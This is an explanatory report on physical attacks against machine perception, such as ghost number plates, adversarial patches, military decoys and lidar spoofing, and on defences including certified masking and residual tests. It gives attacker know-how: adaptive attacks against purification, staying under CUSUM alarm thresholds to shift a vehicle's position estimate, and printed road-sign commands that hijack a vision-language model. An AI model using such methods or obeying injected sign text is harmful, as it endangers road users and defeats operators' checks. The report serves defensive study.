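### Number plates, the best-documented case

Outside research, the fullest record of deliberate deception concerns number plate readers, cameras with software that reads the registrations of passing vehicles. In September 2026 the UK government announced a new policing centre to deal with illegal plates, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. The announcement lists cloned plates copied from another vehicle, "ghost" plates with a transparent film that hides the registration from cameras, and missing plates.

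Of ghost, cloned and missing plates, only ghost plates are a physical attack on perception. A camera reads a cloned plate correctly, and the error arises because the registration belongs to another car. A missing plate gives the software nothing to read. BVRLA's *Crackdown on illegal number plates* (2026) gives official figures for suspected cloning of 7,430 cases in 2021 and 11,395 in 2025. These figures are informative about evasion of enforcement, but they don't measure how often perception fails.

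Ghost plates look normal to people but defeat most plate readers. A parliamentary group estimated that one in 15 UK vehicles has a ghost plate or a similar one. IoTA's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025), which covers the group's report, also mentions more than 4,000 non-compliant plates at one place in Birmingham in two weeks, or nearly 300 a day. Auto Express' *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* gives higher counts from trial cameras that combine infrared and colour images. One near the Dartford Crossing found more than 1,000 ghost plates in a day, and cameras at other sites found between 400 and almost 2,000.

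These counts don't confirm the one-in-15 estimate, because Auto Express doesn't report how many vehicles passed the cameras. At that rate, 1,000 ghost plates would mean about 15,000 vehicles. The counts also come from trials by MAV Systems, the firm that makes the cameras. But if the counts are roughly right, people in the UK defeat these plate readers thousands of times a day, using a product they can buy and no knowledge of machine learning.

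Police use the same physics to detect ghost plates. Greater Manchester Police has trained officers since October 2024 to spot them with an infrared device, though the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates* (2025) classes the practice as "untested".

### Computed patterns in public

There is much less evidence of computed patterns being used in public. Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, developed patterns that leave a license plate legible to people but cause plate-reading software to misread or miss it. The Decoder names two programs he targeted, YOLOv8 and OpenALPR, both of which anyone can obtain for testing. According to Carscoops, a Florida law against devices that stop cameras from capturing a plate may cover a decal with such a pattern. The law's wording is an awkward fit, since the camera does capture a legible plate and only the software fails to read it correctly.

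At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, security professional Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose plate readers many US police forces use. According to TechSpot, Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." He says his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried, and that he has run about 31 million tests.

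Nearly all of those tests took place in Swearingen's home laboratory, and a pattern that works against open-source software may not work against a commercial camera. The report of the drive omits the number of passes, any result for the same car without the pattern, and whether the camera still read the number plate. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera makers can't prepare for them, which also prevents independent tests.

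Adversarial clothing has the same problem. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such products are mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust them without serious testing. Even a tested design could stop working after a software update, and the wearer would probably not find out.

In an older clothing project, Kate Rose printed fabric with pictures of number plates so that plate readers would log her clothes as vehicles, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. This physical attack puts false entries into a database without any intrusion. If the operator later trained a model on those entries, the attack could also become data poisoning.

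### Obstruction, disguise and false video

Many opponents of surveillance use simpler methods than adversarial patterns. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man who blocks a camera on his street with a sign on a rake, inspired by someone in Florida who used a pool skimmer. Flock says that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its products. In San Francisco in 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The sensors correctly detected an object, so this was obstruction more than deception.

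Incidents involving face recognition also need sorting, as two frauds in MITRE's catalogue show. In the United States, a man passed an automated identity check by wearing wigs to match the photographs on forged driving licences. The software correctly matched his face to his own picture, but the name on the licence was false. In China, two people carried out a stored-data attack by feeding prepared video into a tax system's face check in place of a live camera picture. Neither case involved a computed pattern worn in front of a camera.

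### Decoys and paint in war

Armies have reason to deceive machine vision but rarely publish results. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that compare the images they capture with stored ones. Her statement does not establish whether any missile missed.

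The striped trucks are similar. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect. Humphreys said a person can easily see through the disguise, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, says a human always authorises the strike. Stripes could still help a truck if they kept the software from pointing it out to a busy operator.

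Russian forces have also placed uniformed mannequins beside roads, apparently to distract drones that recognise targets by themselves. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that there are no reliable data on whether this works.

Ukraine's own decoys have a better record, according to Ukraine. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that the steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023, and that Ukraine's air force commander said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and air defence systems. It is unclear from those hits whether the decoys deceived software or the people choosing targets. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a veteran who now runs a decoy company says he saw a fake radio call deceive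 Russian soldiers, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

None of these military examples is known to use a computed pattern. The stripes, tyres and mannequins are closer to traditional camouflage and decoys, and they can work against machine perception even if no one has worked out why.

### Documented poisoning

Few poisoning attacks are publicly documented, and the well-known ones did not target perception systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. In another case in MITRE's catalogue, somebody uploaded many altered copies of a ransomware program to a malware-sharing service, and security products classified them as the same family even though some couldn't run. Carlini and colleagues found no malicious use of expired domains. There seems to be no public, confirmed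 case of a criminal or hostile state poisoning a deployed road, rail or surveillance system.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because people notice a covered camera much sooner than a backdoor. Suppose each real case had a chance *r* of becoming public, independently of the others. Zero public cases would then be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected total of up to about

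3 / *r*

real ones. If one case in ten came to light, there could have been 30. The value of *r* is unknown, and 30 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The record still supports a comparison of what attackers demonstrably do, and there simple concealment is far ahead of everything else.

### The dispute over priority

People who think physical attacks get too much attention argue that they are local and unreliable. In the commercial traffic sign tests, only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack succeeded, which supports that view. Industry sources make a similar case about Burbano and colleagues' attack, which uses signs with written commands for a vehicle's AI. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, said that such an attack would matter only if a vehicle relied solely on one model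 for sensing and control. It said its own systems combine several models with safety rules, so "we don't see it as an issue". An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no production car is yet controlled solely by a vision-language model.

Mobileye has an interest in that answer and gave no test results with it. The argument is sound, but it covers only one kind of attack on one kind of vehicle. A plate reader or a fence camera may have no second sensor to check it against, and a false lidar obstacle can trigger a vehicle's own safety rules and make it brake.

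Gupta and Passerone call sensor input the most exposed part of a vehicle's vision system, because an attacker can use cheap patches, signs or lights without access to the model or its training data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025) think defenders usually have the advantage in digital settings but struggle in the physical world, where attackers have more freedom to act covertly. Physical attacks can also cause harm immediately, before anyone can roll back a model.

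These are judgements about opportunity, and neither survey bases them on a count of incidents. Easy access also doesn't make an attack effective. Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, took a middle position when he told Ismail that the sign attack was "a wake-up call, not a crisis".

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the same product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

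Sceptics of physical attacks point to their low chance of success, while those who worry about them point to how many people could attempt one and how much harm a single success could do. Poisoning attempts may be rare, but one success could affect a whole fleet. To use invented figures, 1,000 physical attacks that each have a 1% chance of affecting one vehicle would affect 10 vehicles on average, as would a single poisoning attempt with a 2% chance of affecting 500.

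These averages also don't show how the incidents are distributed, which matters to operators. The physical attacks would cause about ten separate incidents. The poisoning attempt would most likely cause none, but if it succeeded, it would cause 500 at once. A city can tolerate ten misread number plates. A railway may find a single missed vehicle on a level crossing unacceptable, so it has reason to protect individual sites even if attacks usually fail. A company that sends one model to 500,000 cars has more reason to worry about a poisoned update.

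## Defences applied to the image and the model

To defend a sign detector against stickers, a developer can change how the model is trained or process each frame before it reaches the model. Neither approach needs an extra sensor. Both have produced impressive results, but many of those results come from tests in which the attacker did not take the defence into account.

### Training on attacks

Instead of minimising the loss on the training images as they are, adversarial training minimises it on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

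*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises E[ max *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) over all *δ* in *Δ* ]

Here *y* is the correct label and *Δ* is the set of changes the model should withstand. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to resist it. Developers usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small steps that raise the loss and, after each step, brings the change back within *Δ* if it has gone outside. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

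In much of this research, *Δ* allows a small change to every pixel, such as 8 of 255 brightness levels. The protection depends heavily on that choice, as results from the EU-funded GuardAI project show. The project's *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, January 2026) compares defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier labelled 93.84% of clean images correctly, but none under a PGD attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 54.18% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 86.00%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which keeps the total change to the image small but can alter individual pixels more strongly, the adversarially trained model labelled only 7.19% of images correctly.

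A visible patch lies even further outside *Δ*. Take a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the image a distance of

√(224²) × 8/255 ≈ 7

whereas a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, can move it by up to √(32²) × 1 = 32. The patch also contains strong shapes and edges. A model that has learned to ignore faint noise has no reason to ignore a bright, sharply drawn object, because in ordinary pictures such objects are exactly what it should respond to.

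Developers can include patches in *Δ* instead, but the inner search must then find the worst position as well as the worst pattern. A 32-pixel patch fits into this image in 193² = 37,249 positions. Training can sample only some of them, so the model may remain weak against patterns and positions that the search missed.

### Cleaning the image

Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the model sees the frame. LightPure, one of the GuardAI methods, replaces the received frame *x*′ with

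*r*(*x*′) = the *z* that minimises ½‖*x*′ − *z*‖² + *λR*(*z*) + *γQ*(*z*)

The first term keeps the result close to the received frame. *R* uses a small neural network to favour natural-looking pictures, and *Q* penalises the faint, fine-grained detail in which small adversarial changes tend to appear. The weights *λ* and *γ* set the balance between the terms.

Pikoulis and colleagues tested LightPure on segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, here as drivable road or lane marking. LightPure improved the standard overlap score by up to 167% for road and 27% for lane markings compared with the attacked model. These gains are relative, so a rise from 30% to 80% would count as 167%. LightPure ran at 17 frames a second, much faster than the diffusion methods in the same comparison.

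Diffusion methods add noise to the image and then use a generative model to remove it step by step, which is intended to remove the attacker's pattern as well. GuardAI's version, VisionGuard, cuts the number of steps from typically 1,000 to as few as 30. On aerial photographs, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 63.01% but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 87.14% to 70.86%, a loss that an operator would face even when there was no attack.

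Speed is another obstacle. On a small computer of the kind used in drones, VisionGuard needed 7.6 seconds for one high-resolution face image, and a slimmed-down version needed 3.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 43 metres in 3.1 seconds.

The project also cleans lidar data in a similar way, with a module that adds less than 1% to the size of the segmentation model. The researchers ran it on a demonstration vehicle but scored the result against the model's own output on clean data rather than human labels.

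All these purification tests used small, bounded changes to digital data. LightPure would probably keep a bold printed patch in the image, since its first term preserves strong structures. The lidar module's output also stays close to its input, so the module can do little to restore a pedestrian whose echoes an attacker has replaced.

### Finding and removing a patch

Patch removal finds a suspicious region, cuts it out and fills the hole with plausible surroundings. GuardAI's SaliSAM first finds the regions that the attacked model responds to most strongly. It then uses Segment Anything, a general segmentation program, to outline the objects in the picture, and removes those that overlap these regions. SaliSAM does not require training on patches.

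Pikoulis and colleagues compared it with an earlier method, Saliuitl, on pictures of people (INRIA) and everyday objects (Pascal VOC). The table gives the share of successfully attacked images that each method recovered.

| Attack | INRIA: Saliuitl | INRIA: SaliSAM | VOC: Saliuitl | VOC: SaliSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 78.1% | 85.8% | 46.2% | 56.3% |
| Two patches | 83.7% | 81.6% | 38.7% | 46.7% |
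| Triangular patch | 85.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| Several objects attacked | 76.4% | 78.5% | 28.5% | 36.8% |

SaliSAM did better in seven of the eight comparisons, although the report describes it as consistently better. It also spoiled the predictions for more clean images than Saliuitl did, 1.0% against 0% on INRIA and 2.4% against 1.2% on VOC. The tests used YOLOv2, an old detector.

The damage to clean images matters because most cameras rarely see a patch. If a share *a* of all images carries a successful single-patch attack, SaliSAM corrects more VOC images than it spoils only when

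0.563 × *a* > 0.024 × (1 − *a*)

or when *a* is above about 4%. An operator might still accept the trade if a missed person costs far more than a false alarm. The team plans to add a step that checks for a patch first, so that clean images pass through untouched.

Removing a patch also can't recover what it covered. In another GuardAI test, plain grey squares placed on objects in drone footage cut a detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 0.993 to 0.165. The report concludes that attacks don't need sophisticated patterns, but a simpler explanation is that objects seen from a drone are small enough for a 64 × 64 pixel square to hide most of one. Filling in the square with a guess at the background would leave the object missing.

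Patch finders also depend on what their designers expect a patch to look like. *DisPatch* (2025) compares its diffusion-based removal method with several others. In its examples, one of these, NutNet, found two conventional adversarial patches but missed one designed to look natural.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If the defence is a cleaning step *r*, the attacker treats *r* and *f* as a single model and computes the pattern against both:

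*δ*\* = the *δ* that minimises E[ *ℓ*(*f*(*r*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)); *θ*), *y*\*) ]

This is expectation over transformation with *r* added, and *y*\* is again the attacker's chosen wrong label. If *r* contains a step without a usable gradient, such as cutting out a region, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If *r* is random, the attacker averages over many runs. If *r* detects garish colours, the attacker adds a penalty for them.

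In one example from the GuardAI report, a model had to decide whether a face was smiling. Each purification method was tested against an attack that approximated the method's gradients and averaged over its randomness.

| Purification method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a generative model | 93.55% | 0.00% |
| Generative adversarial network with optimisation | 93.49% | 3.41% |
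| Generative adversarial network with encoder | 90.55% | 40.40% |
| Standard diffusion | 89.78% | 55.73% |
| VisionGuard | 92.42% | 78.40% |

Even standard diffusion was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about half the time with only two possible answers. VisionGuard appears much better, but Pikoulis and colleagues attribute its lead to how it "masks the gradient landscape". That calls for caution, because masking the gradient makes a harmful pattern harder for one kind of attack to find but may not remove it. An attacker could look for the pattern without gradients, or compute it on a substitute model.

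Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) warn in *PatchDEMUX* that adaptive attacks can break defences built on clever observations. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, so a developer who wants a lower limit needs a proof.

### The PatchCleanser guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one that works with any image classifier. Its proof covers an attacker who controls every pixel in one region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and knows everything about the defence.

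The method hides parts of the image behind blank masks. Write *x* ⊙ *m* for image *x* with mask *m* over it. The guarantee for an image *x* with correct label *y* needs two conditions:

1. Covering: for every permitted patch, at least one mask in the set hides it completely.
2. Two-mask correctness: *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*₀ ⊙ *m*₁; *θ*) = *y* for every pair of masks *m*₀ and *m*₁ in the set, including pairs in which both are the same mask.

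When a frame arrives, the program applies each mask in turn and records the model's answer. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combines it with each possible second mask. If all the resulting answers for one of these first masks agree, the program outputs that answer. If none of the first masks produces agreement, it outputs the majority answer.

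To see why this works, let *x*′ be the image with a patch and *c* a mask that covers the patch. Once *c* is in place, the patch is invisible, so *x*′ ⊙ *c* = *x* ⊙ *c*. The program can stop in three ways:

- All first-round answers agree. One of them came from *c*, and by the second condition it was *y*. So the output is *y*.
- A minority answer from some mask *m* survives. The second-round masks included *c*, and *f*(*x*′ ⊙ *m* ⊙ *c*; *θ*) = *f*(*x* ⊙ *m* ⊙ *c*; *θ*) = *y*. Since all the answers agreed, the output is *y*.
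- The majority answer wins. Suppose it was wrong. Then *c*, which gave *y*, was in the minority. With *c* in place every second mask also gives *y*, so the program would already have stopped and output *y*. The majority answer must therefore be *y*.

The proof doesn't mention what the patch looks like, so a cleverer pattern can't defeat it.

By default, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks in a 6 × 6 arrangement. The order of two masks makes no difference, so certifying one image takes at most

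36 + (36 × 35)/2 = 36 + 630 = 666

evaluations of the model. For a 32-pixel patch in an image 224 pixels wide, the paper's formulas give masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Each mask hides about 8% of the picture, and the model has to recognise the object with two of them in place.

Xiang and colleagues measured how often it can. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet both conditions, and these are their results with a vision transformer, a common type of image model:

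| Test images | Patch size, share of pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ImageNette, 10 classes | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

PatchCleanser barely lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the undefended model scored 84.8%. The best earlier certified defence reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. For about 22% of ImageNet images, PatchCleanser gives the correct label when the image is clean but can't guarantee it under attack, so an attack on these images may or may not succeed.

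A traffic sign classifier has far fewer classes than ImageNet, so its certified accuracy might be closer to the ImageNette figure. But accuracy would be lower for distant signs, because a stop sign 40 metres away may be only 19 pixels wide in the frame, and a 64-pixel mask could hide it completely.

The defence is also slow. In its most accurate setting it took 672 milliseconds per image, in which time a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 20 frames. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but also lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, or evaluating the masked images in parallel on several processors.

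### Faster and broader certificates

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It arranges the masks so that at least *k* of them cover any permitted patch. If the model's predictions differ across masks and one label occurs exactly *k* times, the program outputs that label. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. By the paper's formula, double coverage of a 32-pixel patch with 64-pixel masks takes 14 × 7 = 98 evaluations. PatchCleanser takes 666 in the worst case, though it usually stops after 36 on a clean image.

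Lyu and colleagues report up to 13.4% higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. However, an attacker who knows their decision rule might try to let one additional masked image keep the correct label, so that the label occurs *k* + 1 times and no longer matches the rule. Anyone relying on the certificate should check that the proofs, which are in a supplement, exclude this case.

PatchCleanser gives each picture a single label, but street scenes contain many objects. Jacob and colleagues extend it by checking separately whether each class, such as person or bicycle, is present. They also use the fact that one patch can't be in two places. If a patch can change the "bicycle" answer only from the bottom left corner and the "person" answer only from near the top, the attacker can change either answer but not both.

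| Test images | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 80 classes | 91.1 | 85.3 | 44.9 |
| Pascal VOC, 20 classes | 96.1 | 92.6 | 56.0 |

The figures are average precision out of 100, for a patch of about 2% of the image and 36 masks. The certified figures are much lower than the clean ones, partly because many objects in MS-COCO are small and the masks hide them. Handling 80 classes need not take 80 times the computation, since one evaluation of a masked image covers every class. Using 16 masks instead of 36 lowered average precision by at most two points and would cut the maximum number of evaluations from 666 to 136.

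This classifier identifies which objects are present but not where they are, and driving requires both. Researchers have also proposed certified defences for detectors, but Jacob and colleagues note that certified robustness is harder to define for them than for classifiers. A patch can hide an object, move its bounding box or add a box where there is no object, and a guarantee against one of these errors doesn't necessarily rule out the others.

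Some methods guarantee only an alarm, which is easier to prove. In the PatchCleanser experiments, an alarm method called Minority Reports reached 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet, but only at a setting that reduced clean accuracy. When Minority Reports and PatchCleanser both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each had a certified accuracy of around 60%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified alarms to images that the model gets wrong even without a patch. An attacker can exploit any alarm method by triggering it constantly, which matters most where nobody is available to take over.

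### Certifying a frame that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's check starts from a clean test image with a known label. A working camera supplies neither. The obvious substitute is to check whether all the masked versions of the incoming frame agree with the model's answer for the unmasked frame. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that a frame with a working patch can never pass. If the clean image *x* met the conditions and the patch changed the model's answer, then the covering mask *c* gives

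*f*(*x*′ ⊙ *c*; *θ*) = *f*(*x*; *θ*) ≠ *f*(*x*′; *θ*)

and the answers disagree. The program can still output the correct label, but it can't certify that label for the frame in question, which is when an operator would most want a certificate.

MRCert solves this by applying different tests to frames that appear clean and frames that appear to carry one patch. On ImageNet, it achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images, while the existing method PatchCURE certified none. The patches were 16 pixels wide and covered 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. The additional certainty takes more computation, because certifying even a clean frame requires testing every combination of up to three masks, which would take 7,806 evaluations with 36 masks.

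### What a certificate leaves out

The guarantee holds only for patches up to the stated size, because the masks must be large enough to cover the patch. When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the masks to allow for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1%. For a patch of 112 × 112, a quarter of the picture, it was 20.5%.

A patch takes up more of the image as a car approaches it. A sticker that fills 2% of the frame at 10 metres fills 8% at 5 metres, so it can exceed the patch size that the certificate covers. Developers can design the defence for larger patches from the start, which barely reduces accuracy on clean images but lowers certified accuracy.

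Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. For 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares. The sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues used several separate pieces, and their posters covered the whole sign, so a mask that covers such a poster also hides the sign.

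The proof usually doesn't cover sensor interference either, because it assumes a patch of limited size in the camera image. A pulsed light can darken the whole frame, and false lidar pulses don't enter through the camera.

### Defending against printed commands

A printed command is hard to filter out of a vision-language model's input because nothing about the picture is abnormal. Purification aims to restore natural images, and a clean, readable sign is already natural. Blanking out all text would stop the command, but it would also hide signs such as "road closed" from the vehicle. A filter could let through only official sign designs, though it would have to recognise them reliably even when they are dirty, damaged or temporary.

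Masking could work in principle, because the PatchCleanser proof holds for any patch content, including words. The model would have to choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "stop" and "go", because free-text answers rarely match word for word. The sign would also have to stay within the size limit, and the operator would need at least 36 answers from a large model for every frame.

Developers can also instruct the model to treat text in the scene as information and never as an order. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it is an empirical defence like the others. Burbano and colleagues' attacker searched for phrases that worked despite the operator's standing instructions, so a fair test of the new instruction would repeat that search with it in place.

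The attacker may not need access to the deployed model for this. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that many systems share the same visual encoders, which turn pictures into a form a language model can use, and that a weakness in one encoder affects every system built on it.

None of the percentages given here for purification, patch removal or masking comes from a test with printed commands, so they can't be used to estimate how well these defences protect against such commands. A useful test would measure how often the model follows a hostile sign with and without the defence, and how often it still follows a genuine one. The second measurement is needed because a model that ignored every sign would never follow a hostile one, but couldn't drive safely.

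## Defences that check sensors against physics and each other

A perception system can check a sensor reading against other information. This can help when a lidar has already registered false pulses, which cleaning or masking a camera image can't fix. If a pedestrian 40 metres ahead vanishes between two lidar scans, software can check the new scan against the previous one, the speed at which a person can move, or the camera image from the same moment.

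These defences check sensor readings over time, against physical laws or across sensors, and many combine these checks. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system, because the system's state can change only in ways that physical laws allow. They classify detection methods by knowledge of these invariants and by sensor redundancy.

Two lidar detectors listed in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* illustrate the idea. ADoPT checks whether points are consistent over time, and Shadow-Catcher looks for the shadows that real objects leave in a point cloud. A lidar at height *s* can't see the ground directly behind an object of height *a* at distance *d*. The hidden strip has a length of

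*d* · *a* / (*s* − *a*)

so an object 1.5 metres tall, 10 metres from a lidar mounted at 2 metres, hides 30 metres of road. A phantom made of scattered false points blocks nothing, and the lidar may still measure road between and behind them. A shadow doesn't prove that an object is real, however, since reflective sheets on the ground can produce a similar gap.

None of these checks catches stickers on a stop sign, which still stays in one place and casts a proper shadow.

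### The residual test

Many checks over time use the same calculation. The system predicts its next reading *x̂*ₖ from earlier ones and from the commands it has given, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading *x*ₖ:

*r*ₖ = *x*ₖ − *x̂*ₖ

The difference *r*ₖ is the residual. In normal operation it averages zero (*Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems*, 2017), and its spread depends on sensor noise and errors in the estimate.

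An alarm that reacts only to single large residuals would miss a small error that keeps recurring. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, therefore adds the residuals up. A common form is

*C*ₖ = max(0, *C*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*), with an alarm when *C*ₖ > *h*

The allowance *b* covers ordinary errors. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) sets *b* so that the sum tends to shrink when there is no attack. In that paper, the prediction is the set of all states a vehicle could have reached since its last measurement, and the residual is the distance from the new measurement to the nearest of those states. After an alarm, either people or a fail-safe controller takes over the driving.

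Suppose a car receives ten position readings a second, with *b* = 5 cm and *h* = 50 cm, and ignore noise. A false jump of 5 metres sets off the alarm at once. If each reading is 10 cm away from its prediction, the sum grows by 5 cm each time and passes the threshold at the eleventh reading, after 1.1 seconds. An attacker who keeps every reading 5 cm from its prediction never sets off the alarm.

### How far an undetected attacker can get

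Staying below the threshold also limits the damage. To avoid an alarm over *n* readings, the attacker must satisfy

Σ |*r*ₖ| ≤ *n* · *b* + *h*

Navigation software usually moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading. If it moves by a share *K* of the residual, and its model of the car's motion is otherwise exact, the attacker can shift the estimated position by at most

*K* · (*n* · *b* + *h*)

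With *K* = 0.2 and the figures above, the limit is 20 cm after one second, 1.1 metres after ten seconds and 6.1 metres after a minute. The test therefore protects well against a brief attack, but a patient attacker could move the car's estimated position into another lane.

Making *b* smaller slows the drift, but *b* has to stay above the average size of ordinary errors to avoid false alarms. Making *K* smaller also helps, because the software then relies more on its own model of the motion. At *K* = 0 the attacker has no influence, but the sensor no longer corrects anything. Avoiding this trade-off would require a perfect model, which would make the sensor unnecessary.

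### SAVIOR

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) make that last point in *SAVIOR* when explaining why undetected attacks exist. Their system applies residual tests to drones and ground vehicles, and they evaluated it against attackers who know how to stay below the threshold. They write that earlier work on such vehicles had not considered these attackers.

SAVIOR first estimates each vehicle's physical properties from recorded commands and sensor readings. For a four-rotor drone, these include its mass, arm length and propeller thrust, which go into 12 equations of motion. While the vehicle is running, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy readings, predicts its state, and a CUSUM test adds up the differences between the predictions and the sensor readings.

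The model for a ground vehicle is much simpler. Let *v* be its speed, *φ* its steering angle, and *a*_f and *a*_r the distances from its centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. The vehicle should turn at a rate of

(*v* / *a*_r) · sin *β*, where tan *β* = *a*_r / (*a*_r + *a*_f) · tan *φ*

With both distances at 1.35 metres, a car steering 5 degrees at 36 km/h should turn by about 18.5 degrees a second. If its gyroscope reports no rotation, something is wrong with the gyroscope, the steering or the grip of the tyres.

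An earlier method by Choi and colleagues used linear equations, which are easier to handle but less accurate in sharp manoeuvres. For example, approximating the sine of 30° (0.5) by the angle in radians (0.524) introduces an error of about 5%. The defender has to widen the allowance to cover such errors, which gives an attacker more room. Quinonez and colleagues say that an attacker could exploit a linear model to crash a drone without being detected.

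They also chose CUSUM, which does not reset at fixed times, over sums taken in fixed time windows. If a window ends halfway through an attack and the sum restarts from zero, the sum may stay below the threshold in both windows.

The team built SAVIOR into two widely used open-source systems and ran it on an Intel Aero drone and a model rally car. They report that it detected more attacks than earlier tools, and did so faster, with fewer false alarms and little extra computation. It works only if at least one combination of sensor and motor command can reveal the false signal, so they exclude attackers who control every such combination.

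SAVIOR's equations describe the vehicle's own movement, so it can check a gyroscope reading or a satellite position but can't predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. A learned model could attempt such predictions, but *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* warns of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a learned safety checker confidently but wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe. The danger is greatest if the checker bases its predictions on the same manipulated sensor data it is supposed to test.

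### Asking the sensor a question

A system can also make a small change that an attacker doesn't expect and check whether the readings respond correctly. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) does this through a machine's actuators, such as motors or valves, which add a small, secret, random variation to their normal commands. Genuine readings of the machine's behaviour should contain traces of this variation, so missing traces can reveal a replay of older readings. The traces remain if an attacker only adds an error to the genuine readings, so the test must also look for excess error.

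Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) apply a similar idea to the signal that an active sensor sends out, in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*. Their method, known as PyCRA, has the sensor stop transmitting at random moments. Let *q*ₖ be 1 when the sensor transmits and 0 when it pauses, *g* the genuine echo, *a*ₖ the attacker's signal and *n*ₖ the noise. The receiver gets

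*u*ₖ = *q*ₖ · *g* + *a*ₖ + *n*ₖ

During a pause, only *a*ₖ + *n*ₖ remains, so a strong signal shows that somebody else is transmitting.

If a lidar skipped 1% of its pulses at random, the chance of no pause among 300 pulses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 100,000 pulses a second, a continuous stream of false pulses would almost certainly overlap a pause within a few milliseconds. Light from a passing car's lidar could also arrive during a pause, so the system would need to detect light in several pauses before it raised an alarm.

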